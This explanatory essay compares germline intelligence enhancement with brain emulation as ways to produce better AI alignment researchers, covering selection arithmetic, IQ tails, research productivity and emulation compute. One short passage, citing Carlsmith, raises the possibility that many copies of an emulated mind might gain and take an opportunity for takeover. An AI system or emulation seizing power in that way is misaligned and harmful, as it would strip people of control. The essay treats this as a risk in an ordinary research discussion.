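# Smarter humans or faster, copied human minds for solving AI alignment

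## The two routes and the question between them

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems, including ones smarter than people, that reliably pursue what their makers intend. It matters most for dangerous AI, meaning AI capable enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe if misaligned. One difficulty, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), is that developers cannot safely test a sufficiently advanced AI by putting it in situations where it could do serious harm and seeing whether it misbehaves. Researchers instead have to measure stand-ins, such as honesty, and judge how well these predict whether the AI would misbehave. There are no clear criteria for that judgement, and people make systematic errors in it.

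Some people doubt that today's researchers can solve AI alignment before dangerous AI arrives, or at all. One response is to produce better researchers, and two proposals would do this by starting from human minds. The biological proposal is to create an enhanced cohort, a group of people several standard deviations more intelligent than average and, in the ambitious versions, smarter than anyone now alive. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely a trait varies; on the IQ scale it is 15 points.) The computational proposal is to build emulations, computer models of particular people's brains that are detailed enough to think and act as those people would. The person whose brain is modeled is called the original. Engineers could run an emulation faster than a living brain and copy it as often as their hardware allowed.

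### What each route would supply

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of the biological route, compares many methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* and favors germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with higher IQ. He bases his estimate of the gain on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is the square root of that, about 0.35, which he rounds down to one third. Raising a genome's score by 10 standard deviations (SDs) should therefore raise expected IQ by at least 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. His optimistic upper limit for editing the brain cells of living adults is a gain of 2 or 3 SDs.

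His target of many people at 7 SDs above the mean is higher than either figure. At his rate of a third of an SD in ability per SD on the score, a genome that began at the average would need to gain 21 SDs on the score, unless better scores are developed or the parents start well above average. No one knows whether the small effects that geneticists estimated in ordinary people would keep adding up that far from the average. So "several SDs" covers a wide range, and the first enhanced cohorts might well fall near the bottom of it. Whatever their ability, these researchers would start as infants, each with one brain running at the usual speed.

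Emulation would instead copy an existing mind. Benson-Tilsen describes the recipe as working out how neurons function, scanning a brain and simulating the scan, after which programmers could try to improve the result. Without that last step, the emulation would keep the original person's knowledge, habits and blind spots. Its advantages would come from running on a computer, which would make it fast and easy to copy and let researchers inspect everything that goes on inside it.

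He doubts the recipe. Neuroscientists partly understand what a neuron does within a second, he writes, but know almost nothing about the processes that take longer than about five seconds, and thinking depends on those too. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review by the neuroscientists and AI researchers Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, includes detailed brain simulation among the options, but describes a full solution at that level of detail as many years away and very inefficient to compute. Partial progress could also be hazardous. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, links emulation research to neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's design without reproducing any particular person. A project that aimed at emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first, without human values that people could rely on.

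### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book contains the usual vocabulary for comparing these gains. He defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many general domains, and he distinguishes three forms of it.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any present organisation. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them working at the same time. A quality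 superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking, by a margin like that between humans and chimpanzees or dolphins.

Emulation is meant to increase the speed and number of researchers, and enhancement their quality. Enhancement may not reach Bostrom's bar for quality, which is very high. He expects biological enhancement to produce relatively weak forms of superintelligence at best, and a person at 7 SDs would still have ordinary human genes in an unusual combination. An emulation running at ten times human speed would also fall short of his bar for speed. This section uses his three forms of superintelligence as directions in which a researcher, or a body of researchers, can improve.

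Each direction's uses depend on what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks a form of superintelligence can carry out itself. Indirect reach also includes what it could do after inventing one of the other forms. Bostrom rates all three forms as equal in indirect reach, since any of them could in time build the others. This suggests a strategy of using one form to develop another, but the equivalence is little help to anyone who needs alignment research by a deadline.

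Bostrom is more tentative about direct reach, and thinks there may be no definite ordering. Other things equal, he expects speed to be best for serial work, where each step depends on the last. He expects number to be best for parallel work, which many people can divide up, and for tasks that call for many perspectives. Quality is "in some vague sense" the most capable, because it might solve problems that no quantity of ordinary thought could. He thinks such problems would have many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that anyone can check independently, and would perhaps need concepts too deep for present humans to find. He notes that a lone genius can write *In Search of Lost Time*, but that it is far from clear an office building full of hacks could produce its equal.

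Bostrom doesn't rank speed above number, but there is a good argument that he should. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on his third chapter, a fast mind can do anything a comparable crowd can, at least as well, because it doesn't have to split the task or pass messages. For example, a person at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed find it only a bit sooner than one. The notes raise one exception, the variety of knowledge within a group, but discount it because a single fast mind could also vary its approach over time. This seems right in theory, but in practice a mind that has spent years on one approach may not be able to drop it at will, so the exception might be larger than the notes allow.

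One reader who commented on the notes criticised MegaEarth by pointing out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton, while today's much larger scientific workforce does not seem to produce proportionally more Newtons. He blamed the way science is organised, saying it produces more work than scientists can notice or absorb. Others replied that earlier generations had made the easier discoveries. Neither side posted data that would show which explanation is right. If attention is the limit, more copied researchers would run into it straight away, whereas if the remaining problems are just harder, the copies would still solve them, only more slowly.

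### The IQ scale and its far end

The quality route needs a measure of how much smarter its people would be, and its advocates generally use IQ. An IQ score is at bottom a rank. Test makers give the test to a large sample, order the results, and place them on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. Seven SDs above the mean corresponds to an IQ of 205. Under a normal curve the share of people more than *z* SDs above the mean is

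1 − Φ(*z*) ≈ e^(−*z*²/2) / (*z*√(2π)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the approximation on the right is good for large *z*. The table gives exact tail values, rounded, for a world of 8 billion people.

| SDs above the mean | IQ | One person in | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 3.5 million | 2,300 |
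| 6 | 190 | 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 800 billion | 0.01 |

Benson-Tilsen rounds the last figure to one in 10¹², which makes no practical difference. The curve thins out faster the further out it goes. Going from 2 SDs to 3 cuts the number of people by a factor of 17, and going from 6 to 7 cuts it by nearly 800. Demographers usually put the number of humans who have ever lived at a little over 100 billion, so if the curve holds, probably no one has ever reached 7 SDs.

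These figures are extrapolations. Test makers norm their tests on at most a few thousand people, and a sample of 5,000 has only about a one-in-seven chance of including anyone above 4 SDs. Nobody has observed the shape of the distribution beyond that point. Scores also follow a normal curve partly because test makers fit them to one, and real ability could have a fatter or thinner tail. No test measures an IQ of 205, so the figure only describes where a person would fall if the curve held far past the data.

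IQ also differs from the abilities alignment needs. Benson-Tilsen calls it a very imperfect but sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability, while the virtues he actually wants include philosophical skill, creativity, taste, wisdom and judgement. His case depends heavily on the proxy being sufficient. IQ correlates with some of these virtues among ordinary people, but the correlation may not hold at the extremes, so a cohort that geneticists had selected hard for test scores might be less exceptional in judgement than its scores suggested.

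### Who has posed the choice

Benson-Tilsen argues for enhancement because he thinks people alive today cannot work out how to build general AI that leads to a humane future. Doing so, he writes, probably requires solving philosophical problems that are too hard for the present population in the few decades available. He regards strong amplification as the only way forward.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since long before the current AI boom, reach a similar conclusion. They think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They don't belong with the biologists, though, because the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes MIRI's January 2024 strategy update in a footnote, and the only example of cognitive enhancement it gives is "uploading", another word for emulation.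 Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter people to take over the problem, and they seem to see uploading as one way to get them, presumably because engineers could then improve a mind running in software.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith groups both routes under "enhanced human labor", which he defines as human labor of significantly higher quality than anything available now. The category includes biological interventions, brain-computer interfaces and emulation. These belong together because a person with an altered genome, or a faithful emulation, starts out with human motives, whereas the makers of an AI have to instil motives in it. Carlsmith therefore counts an emulation as AI labor if it is too crude to preserve the original's motives. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulations are quite likely to fail in this way, because the deep brain structures that carry much of what people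 value are also the hardest to model, and engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work.

Human motives may be less reassuring than they appear. Carlsmith suggests that people are comfortable with one another's motives largely because society limits what any individual can get away with, and there is no record of humans routinely turning down a takeover that was open to them and likely to succeed. A cohort of geniuses might one day have such an option, and ten thousand copies of a single fast mind might have it too, probably sooner.

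Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a step-by-step argument for emulated alignment researchers specifically, as one of several alternatives to his preferred plan. Making superintelligent AI safe may take a great deal of difficult work, and once AI systems do much of the research that makes AI more capable, safety work that depends on slow, scarce humans will fall behind. He would prefer to build AI that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, but this requires some prior success at giving AI human-like values, and developers may fail. Enhanced humans would already have such values, but biology makes them slow to produce and slow at work. When time is short, he argues, only a form of enhanced human without those limits will do. Emulation is the only one he knows of, and he would use AI to speed up its development. He still expects most versions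 of this plan to need significant restraint in AI development, and considers it unwise to bank on.

The argument is good on speed but weaker on ability. Carlsmith turns to enhanced labor partly for the case in which no amount of research at the level of today's top experts would be enough. But a faithful emulation of a top expert would still work at that level, however fast it ran and however many copies there were. Its advantage over an equally able AI would be its motives, and good motives would not help it find an idea beyond its ability.

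How much emulation would help therefore depends on what is holding alignment back. The field might be hours-limited, meaning that it needs more competent work. In that case fast copies of good researchers are close to ideal, and enhancing a cohort of humans is a slow way to add a few very good researchers. Or the field might be insight-limited, meaning that it needs ideas that few or no current researchers can produce. Then ten thousand copies of someone who cannot find the idea may not find it either. Speed might change this, since an emulation could spend a subjective century on one problem, far longer than any living researcher will. But nobody knows whether a very good mind with a hundred years to think would arrive at what a better mind sees in one year.

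## What several standard deviations of extra intelligence would add

How much an enhanced cohort could add to alignment depends on how far biologists can raise ability and how much research improves as ability rises. Geneticists have a standard formula for estimating the rise in ability. Evidence for the effect on research comes only from studies of existing people, hardly any of whom are more than 4 or 5 standard deviations above the mean.

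### The arithmetic of selection

Breeders of plants and animals estimate what they will gain from selection as

gain = *i* × *r* × σ.

Here *i* is the selection intensity, which is how many SDs the chosen candidate is above the average candidate in the breeder's ranking. The accuracy *r* is the correlation between that ranking and the trait the breeder wants, and σ is the SD of the trait among the candidates. Picking the best of ten gives an *i* of about 1.54, because the highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average that many SDs above the mean.

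Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, applied this reasoning to couples using in vitro fertilization (IVF), who could have a clinic rank their embryos by predicted IQ and implant the best. They put σ at 7.5 IQ points, half the standard deviation of the general population. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225. If half of that is additive, meaning that it comes from the summed effects of many genetic variants, then the additive variance among children of the same parents is half as large again, about 56, and its square root is 7.5. If the clinic knew the additive part perfectly, *r* would be 1, and the best of ten embryos would on average gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, over a random one. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, describes a simulation of 10 million couples that gave the same figure.

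Real clinics know far less. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, uses a large sibling study's estimate that common variants explain 14% of IQ variance within families. On that estimate, choosing the best of ten embryos using a perfect score built from those variants would gain about 6 IQ points.

Existing scores do worse. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) tested a published score on British twins. The score correlated 0.30 with general cognitive ability among unrelated young adults, but differences in score between fraternal twins correlated only 0.15 with differences in their ability. The gap arises because geneticists build these scores by comparing strangers, whose variants are correlated with features of the families that raised them, such as income and education.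 Fraternal twins share a family, so comparing them isolates the effect of the variants on the person who has them. The twin figure is the relevant one for enhancement because engineers would change the child's genome but not the family.

| Embryos to choose from | Selection intensity | Points gained, additive part fully known | Points gained, perfect common-variant score | Points gained, score tested by Lin and colleagues |
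|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

The last column assumes that the SD of IQ among siblings is 11 points. IVF would reduce these gains further, because some embryos don't survive freezing and others fail to implant. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models those losses for two groups of patients and estimates gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points with the best score available in 2016.

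Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only doubles the gain, so no one will reach several SDs by choosing from a bigger batch. The alternative is to select repeatedly, which Shulman and Bostrom call iterated embryo selection. A laboratory picks the best embryos, turns their stem cells into sperm and eggs, crosses these to make new embryos, and repeats the process, with each generation taking six months or less. Five rounds of best-of-ten would add 58 points if the additive part were fully known and the embryos stayed as varied as before. They would become slightly less varied, because selection uses up the donors' variation. The laboratory would also need many donors, or would have to use some of its selection to avoid inbreeding. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, but thought that eggs and sperm made from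 stem cells could enable very large changes.

Benson-Tilsen's 50 points come from the same formula, with an *i* of 10, an *r* of one third and a σ of 15. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he gets the 10 from a related method that selects at meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. He guesses it would cost about $100,000 and take a few months per genome, if biologists can learn to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in culture. He considers this part fairly tractable and thinks the main bottleneck is getting the resulting cell into the chemical state from which a healthy baby can develop.

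His *r* is more open to question, because researchers usually measure a score's accuracy in unrelated people. The next table shows how much the result depends on *r*.

| Accuracy | Where the figure comes from | Gain from 10 SDs on the score | SDs on the score needed to gain 7 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Lin and colleagues, fraternal twins | 1.5 SDs (23 points) | 47 |
| 0.33 | Benson-Tilsen | 3.3 SDs (50 points) | 21 |
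| 0.37 | Perfect common-variant score, 14% of variance within families | 3.7 SDs (56 points) | 19 |
| 0.57 | Perfect common-variant score, Branwen's 33% of variance | 5.7 SDs (86 points) | 12 |

The top row is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. The score that Lin and colleagues tested dates from 2018, and larger samples will produce better ones. Short, noisy tests also make any score look less accurate than it is. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, for example, the score's correlation with underlying ability is 1/√0.6, or about 1.3, times the measured one. But if the 14% figure is roughly right, Benson-Tilsen's one third is already close to the best that common variants can do, and improving on it much would take knowledge of rare variants that geneticists mostly lack.

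### Adding up effects beyond the observed range

The genome has room for a gain of 10 or 20 SDs on a score. Suppose a simplified trait depends on *N* variants of equal effect, each as common as its alternative. Most people have close to half the favorable versions, and a genome with all of them would be √(2*N*) SDs above the mean, or about 45 SDs for 1,000 variants. No one has ever been near that point because a person almost never inherits so many favorable variants by chance.

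It is uncertain how such a person would turn out. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu explains why differences between people are approximately linear in their genes. Lin and colleagues checked this for cognitive and educational traits by adding a squared term to their model, and found no sign of a curve. But they had tests from only two or three thousand unrelated people at each age, and a sample of that size contains almost no one beyond 3.5 SDs on the score, so the relationship could still bend badly by 10 SDs.

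There are reasons to expect that intelligence would not keep rising linearly as edits accumulate. *Heritable polygenic editing* points out that most variants affect several traits, and that the effects of a new combination on development before birth are hard to predict. Genomes edited for a very large change might not be viable. Evolution has also kept variants with large effects rare across many traits, which suggests that big changes are harmful on average. *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* gives similar warnings for livestock, where variants may also interact in ways that adding up their separate effects would miss.

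Benson-Tilsen discusses a version of this worry under the name Algernon's law. If evolution could easily have made people smarter and didn't, then being smarter probably hurt survival or reproduction in some way. He thinks there are ways around this. Natural selection is too weak to remove all of people's mildly harmful mutations, but a laboratory could select much more strongly. Some of the old disadvantages, such as a brain that needs more food, also no longer matter. He stops at 7 SDs because he regards going further as an unnecessary risk.

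Breeders have pushed traits in maize and chickens far outside the range of the ancestral population, which is somewhat encouraging. But they did it over dozens of generations and discarded the failures in each one. A project that jumped 10 SDs in one step would have no intermediate generations to learn from, and its failures would be children. A cautious project would go in stages, but at each stage the children would have to grow up before anyone could measure the result.

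### How able the cohort would actually be

Fifty extra IQ points would bring someone with an average genome to an IQ of about 150. If the normal curve holds, nearly 4 million people alive today already score that high. An enhanced cohort meant to outdo current researchers would therefore need parents of above-average intelligence.

Children of exceptional parents fall back part of the way towards the mean, because some of the parents' advantage came from luck and surroundings that they can't pass on. If both parents are at 3 SDs and half the variance is additive, their children will average 1.5 SDs without any intervention. Adding Benson-Tilsen's 3.3 SDs raises the average to 4.8, an IQ of 172. With the twin figure of 0.15, the same 10 SDs of selection would raise it only to 3.0, the parents' own level.

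If the children's scores varied around their average as much as siblings' do, with a standard deviation of 11 points (about 0.73 population SDs), a cohort of 1,000 averaging 4.8 SDs would include about one child above the target of 7 SDs. Some of that variation would be luck on the test, however.

Adult editing could in principle start from a higher base, because it could be used on people who are already outstanding researchers. Benson-Tilsen puts the maximum gain at 2 or 3 SDs because an adult's learning windows have closed, many relevant genes are no longer active, and the edits would miss many cells. Even so, a researcher at 4 SDs who gained 2 would overtake most of the cohort described above. Getting the editing tools into the brain is still difficult, and the tools damage DNA.

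### What ability does for research

Much of the long-term evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed several thousand Americans who took the SAT, a university entrance exam, by about age 13. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) covers 1,586 participants from the top 1% of ability, tracked for more than 25 years. Among participants with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, master's or doctorate, those who had scored higher at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

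Reviews differ widely on how much more gifted groups achieve than the general population. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that they earn doctorates, publications, patents and university tenure at two to eight times the general rate. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* reports that they earn PhDs at fifty times the general rate. The discrepancy comes partly from who counts as gifted, since the fiftyfold figure is from a follow-up of 320 SMPY participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000.

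The ratios are easier to compare as factors per SD of ability. People in the top 1% average about 2.7 SDs above the mean, so a ratio of two to eight equals a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 per SD. People in the top 1 in 10,000 average about 4 SDs above the mean, so a ratio of 50 equals a factor of about 2.7 per SD. However, a doctorate is a poor measure of how good someone's research was.

Mathematics offers a better measure of output. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced the careers of about 4,700 people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Among contestants from the same country, each extra point out of 42 was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications later in life and about 4.5% more citations. Olympiad scores typically have an SD of around 10 points, so a difference of one SD compounds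 to about 1.3 times as many publications and 1.55 times as many citations.

Contestants are a selected group, so those 10 points correspond to less than one SD of ability in the general population. If they correspond to half an SD, the factors per population SD become 1.7 and 2.4. No one has measured this fraction, and a smaller one would make the factors larger. Some of the effect also comes from stronger contestants being more likely to become mathematicians, which would not apply to a cohort whose members had all chosen to do alignment research.

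Invention shows a similar pattern. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) matched patent records and parents' incomes to scores from the intelligence test that the Finnish army gives nearly every young man in the country. IQ predicted who became an inventor more strongly than it predicted who became a doctor or a lawyer. The link held between brothers close in age, so a privileged home can't fully explain it.

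### Does ability stop mattering?

Some psychologists hold the "threshold hypothesis" that intelligence helps creativity only up to a point, usually put at an IQ of about 120, and that other qualities decide who does original work above it. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* reviewed the evidence, from samples of 88 to more than 12,000 people, and found that nearly every study reported a different threshold. Much of this research uses creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for an object, which are a poor guide to whether someone will prove a theorem. Studies of real achievement find no plateau within the top 1% of ability.

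A different objection draws on a study by the psychologist Lewis Terman, who in the 1920s selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs and followed them through life. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* notes that some scholars cite the study as evidence that high ability doesn't guarantee eminence. None of the children he selected won a Nobel Prize, but two boys his testers had rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics.

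The story is weaker evidence than it seems. Roughly one in a million Americans of that generation won a science Nobel. Even if Terman's children were 100 times as likely as average to win one, we would expect only 0.15 winners among 1,500, so finding none is unsurprising. The two misses do count against the test. An IQ score from one day in childhood is a noisy measure of what makes a great physicist, and selecting genomes to raise such scores would have the same weakness.

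Training and circumstances also matter, and they are hard to separate from ability. Students whom a talent search picks out at 13 often get better teaching afterwards, so part of the SMPY students' advantage may come from that teaching. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries published about a third fewer papers than equally high scorers from rich countries and received less than half as many citations. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that more than half of the American Nobel laureates she studied had worked under older laureates, although the older laureates presumably also picked the best students. *What Happened to the Participants of the Math Olympiad 1971*, a case study of Hungary's winning team, notes that gifted young people differ enormously in drive and in what they care about.

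Ability still matters, but an enhanced cohort would not automatically get the other ingredients. Its first members would have no teachers as able as themselves, and alignment would be competing for them with every other subject that interests clever people, including building more capable AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) treated iterated embryo selection as a serious influence on the odds of safe AI but left open whether it would raise or lower them. A smarter population might be wiser about AI, but it might also speed up capabilities more than safety if capabilities research is easier to divide among many people.

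### The multiplier and its limits

Estimates of how much each extra SD multiplies output range from about 1.3 to 2.7, and a doubling is a reasonable working figure. The table shows what different factors would imply for an enhanced researcher compared with a current one at 3 SDs.

| Output factor per SD | Cohort averaging 4.8 SDs | Cohort averaging 7 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 times | 5 times |
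| 2 | 3.5 times | 16 times |
| 3 | 7 times | 81 times |

The left-hand column is a modest extrapolation, because Olympiad gold medallists are probably near that level in mathematics. Multiplying by 16 or 81 is little more than a guess. The factor might shrink, since researchers can only write, check and discuss so many papers, however quickly they have ideas. It might also grow if the top researchers differ from others less in how much work they do than in doing work others can't.

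These studies measure average output of papers, citations and patents, which are units of ordinary work. If progress on alignment is limited by hours of research, that is the right measure, and 100 people working at 3.5 times the usual rate would do the work of about 350 current researchers. This would be a large addition to a small field, but a poor result for two decades or more of effort. The case for enhancement therefore rests mostly on the possibility that more able people reach results that less able people wouldn't reach in any amount of time.

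### Problems out of reach

Yudkowsky argues for this by comparing humans with chimpanzees. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he points out that the human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that evolution produced it in a few million years by modifying the same basic design. Scientific ability grew by much more than three or four times, since no number of chimpanzees could work out calculus, however long they had. If one modest change in brains made possible everything humans have done since, another might make it possible to solve problems that humans can't.

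The gap shows that such barriers can exist, which is a good reason to doubt that intelligence is just speed. It is much less clear whether another barrier lies a few SDs above the best living researchers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution did not select chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so their failure at it tells us little about what extra brainpower adds. Much of the human advantage may also come from language. Once a species can pass on what it learns, knowledge accumulates over generations, and a small difference in individual ability becomes a very large one in results. A cohort at 7 SDs would not have this advantage over other people, who can already pass on what they learn.

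The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. With writing, a person can break a problem into pieces small enough to hold in mind. Deutsch's claim is hard to refute, but it doesn't match experience very well. Most people who find university mathematics impossible do not become research mathematicians when given more time, though perhaps few of them really try.

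A simple model from test theory helps to show what the dispute is about. Psychometricians often write the chance that a person of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty *b* as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(θ − *b*))),

where *k* sets how sharply success depends on ability. When the problem is much too hard, *P* is close to e^(−*k*(*b* − θ)), so each SD of ability that a person lacks divides the chance by the same factor. If that factor is 3, someone 4 SDs short succeeds about once in 81 attempts. Under this model nothing is strictly out of reach, because enough attempts make up for any shortfall.

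That works only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success and somebody notices when one succeeds. People who lack a concept tend to fail in the same way every time, as chimpanzees presumably would with calculus. Testimony about exceptional people doesn't settle whether greater intelligence adds something that speed does not. Hsu's paper opens with two remarks about the mathematician John von Neumann. The physicist Hans Bethe thought that von Neumann's brain belonged to a new species superior to humans. Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann was as much faster than Fermi as Fermi was than the student. Fermi was describing speed, and by most accounts he contributed more to physics than von Neumann did.

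### Telling a real solution from a seeming one

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that smarter people would be better at noticing when they don't have a solution. They don't consider alignment unsolvable, but they think humans are not at the level where believing they have a solution is good evidence that they have one. Their example is the alchemists, who couldn't tell knowing how to turn lead into gold from merely thinking they knew, though the two ought to feel different. In most fields this does little lasting damage because experiments eventually correct the mistake, but a mistake about superintelligence might leave no one to learn from it.

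Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would begin to see and correct for their own biases. Such people would still make many mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident in new fields. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Einstein shows something similar is possible, since he worked out general relativity from a few faint hints, long before satellite clocks could have made the answer obvious.

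In a field without decisive experiments, this ability could matter more than output, because more output can't make up for poor judgement. Suppose one in a thousand proposed solutions to alignment is sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones but also 10% of the unsound ones. Then fewer than one in a hundred accepted proposals would work, and producing ten times as many proposals wouldn't change that ratio. If better reviewers accepted only 0.1% of the unsound ones, nearly half of the accepted proposals would work.

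It is doubtful that intelligence supplies the judgement, at least within the range psychologists have studied. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, reviewed experiments on how people weigh evidence for and against their own opinions, and found that more intelligent people favored their own side about as much as anyone else. Forecasting tournaments run by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues provide some contrary evidence, since people who scored higher on intelligence tests predicted world events more accurately. But those forecasters got regular feedback on their accuracy, and practice and teamwork also improved their results.

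The historical examples also support both sides. Even Newton, one of the ablest people who ever lived, spent years on alchemy without being able to tell that it wouldn't work. Einstein devoted much of his last three decades to a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their claim is about people smarter than either man, and the historical record doesn't rule that claim out. But no one has observed people at that level, and the trend below it supports the claim only weakly.

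Researchers could at least test a cohort before anyone relied on it. Its members could attempt hard problems whose answers others can check, such as mathematical conjectures whose proofs a computer can verify, and say how sure they were before the check. If the proofs they called certain almost always held up, while those of today's best mathematicians did not, that would be evidence for the change Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The same people might still be less reliable about alignment, where they could not learn from checked answers in the same way.

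## What running a mind faster would add

Enhanced humans would get one year of thinking out of each calendar year, but an emulation could get more. Its speed-up is the number of subjective years it experiences in one calendar year. At a speed-up of 10, an emulation might finish in two years a project that would take the original person twenty, if engineers can reach that speed and the project is mostly thinking.

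### What sets the speed

A computer simulates a brain in small time steps. At each step, its chips calculate the new state of every part of the model, then send each other data on which neurons have fired. If a step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, the emulation runs at the speed of a living brain when the chips finish each step in a tenth of a millisecond, and at ten times that speed when they finish in a hundredth. Its speed depends on how much calculation each step needs, the hardware available and how long signals take to travel between chips.

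The amount of computation depends on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed at levels of detail from whole groups of neurons down to single molecules. They multiplied the number of parts by the operations each part takes per update and by the number of updates per second. For example, a model with 10¹³ connections between groups of neurons needs 10¹⁵ operations a second if each connection takes one operation per update and the computer updates it 100 times a second.

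| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | Operations per second at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² |
| Chemicals of metabolism | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10²⁵ |
| Random behavior of single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ |

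Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10¹² to 10²⁸. According to AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collected such estimates, the participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought the levels at 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ most plausible.

Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gives a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for matching the brain's performance on tasks, assuming someone had an efficient program for them. An emulation also has to reproduce the way one particular brain does those tasks, including the wasteful parts. So 10¹⁵ is a reasonable guess at what a very streamlined emulation might need, but probably too low for the first one.

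*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent figures. In the more realistic of its two scenarios, which divides each neuron into five compartments, emulating a human brain takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses, the connections between neurons. The scenario leaves out long-term plasticity, the slow changes in synapses through which a brain learns. Without it, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so it would be no use as a researcher.

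*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, starts from these figures and adds plasticity, which roughly doubles the computation. It then cuts the total by much more, because most neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, and a program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives can skip nearly all the work. The result is between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. The memo describes these estimates, made with the help of the AI model Claude, as rough, and nobody has tried the method at close to the necessary scale.

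### Memory, signals and the first emulations

With the calculation reduced this far, memory becomes the main constraint, because the chips have to hold the state of 170 trillion synapses whether or not they are active. A single emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, by the memo's estimate. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, the announcement of the 2025 report, also lists memory capacity as a main bottleneck for simulating mammalian brains.

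The memo puts the maximum at about five times human speed. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate a step. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, it has 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation takes.

This ceiling applies to a particular design and budget. If engineers spread the same brain over 200,000 chips, each chip would need only about 1.1 microseconds for its share of each step. A network round trip adds about another microsecond, so a step would take at least 2 microseconds and the speed-up would be at most about 50. Adding more chips would help little. To go much faster, engineers would have to build specialized hardware with the memory and processors packed closely together.

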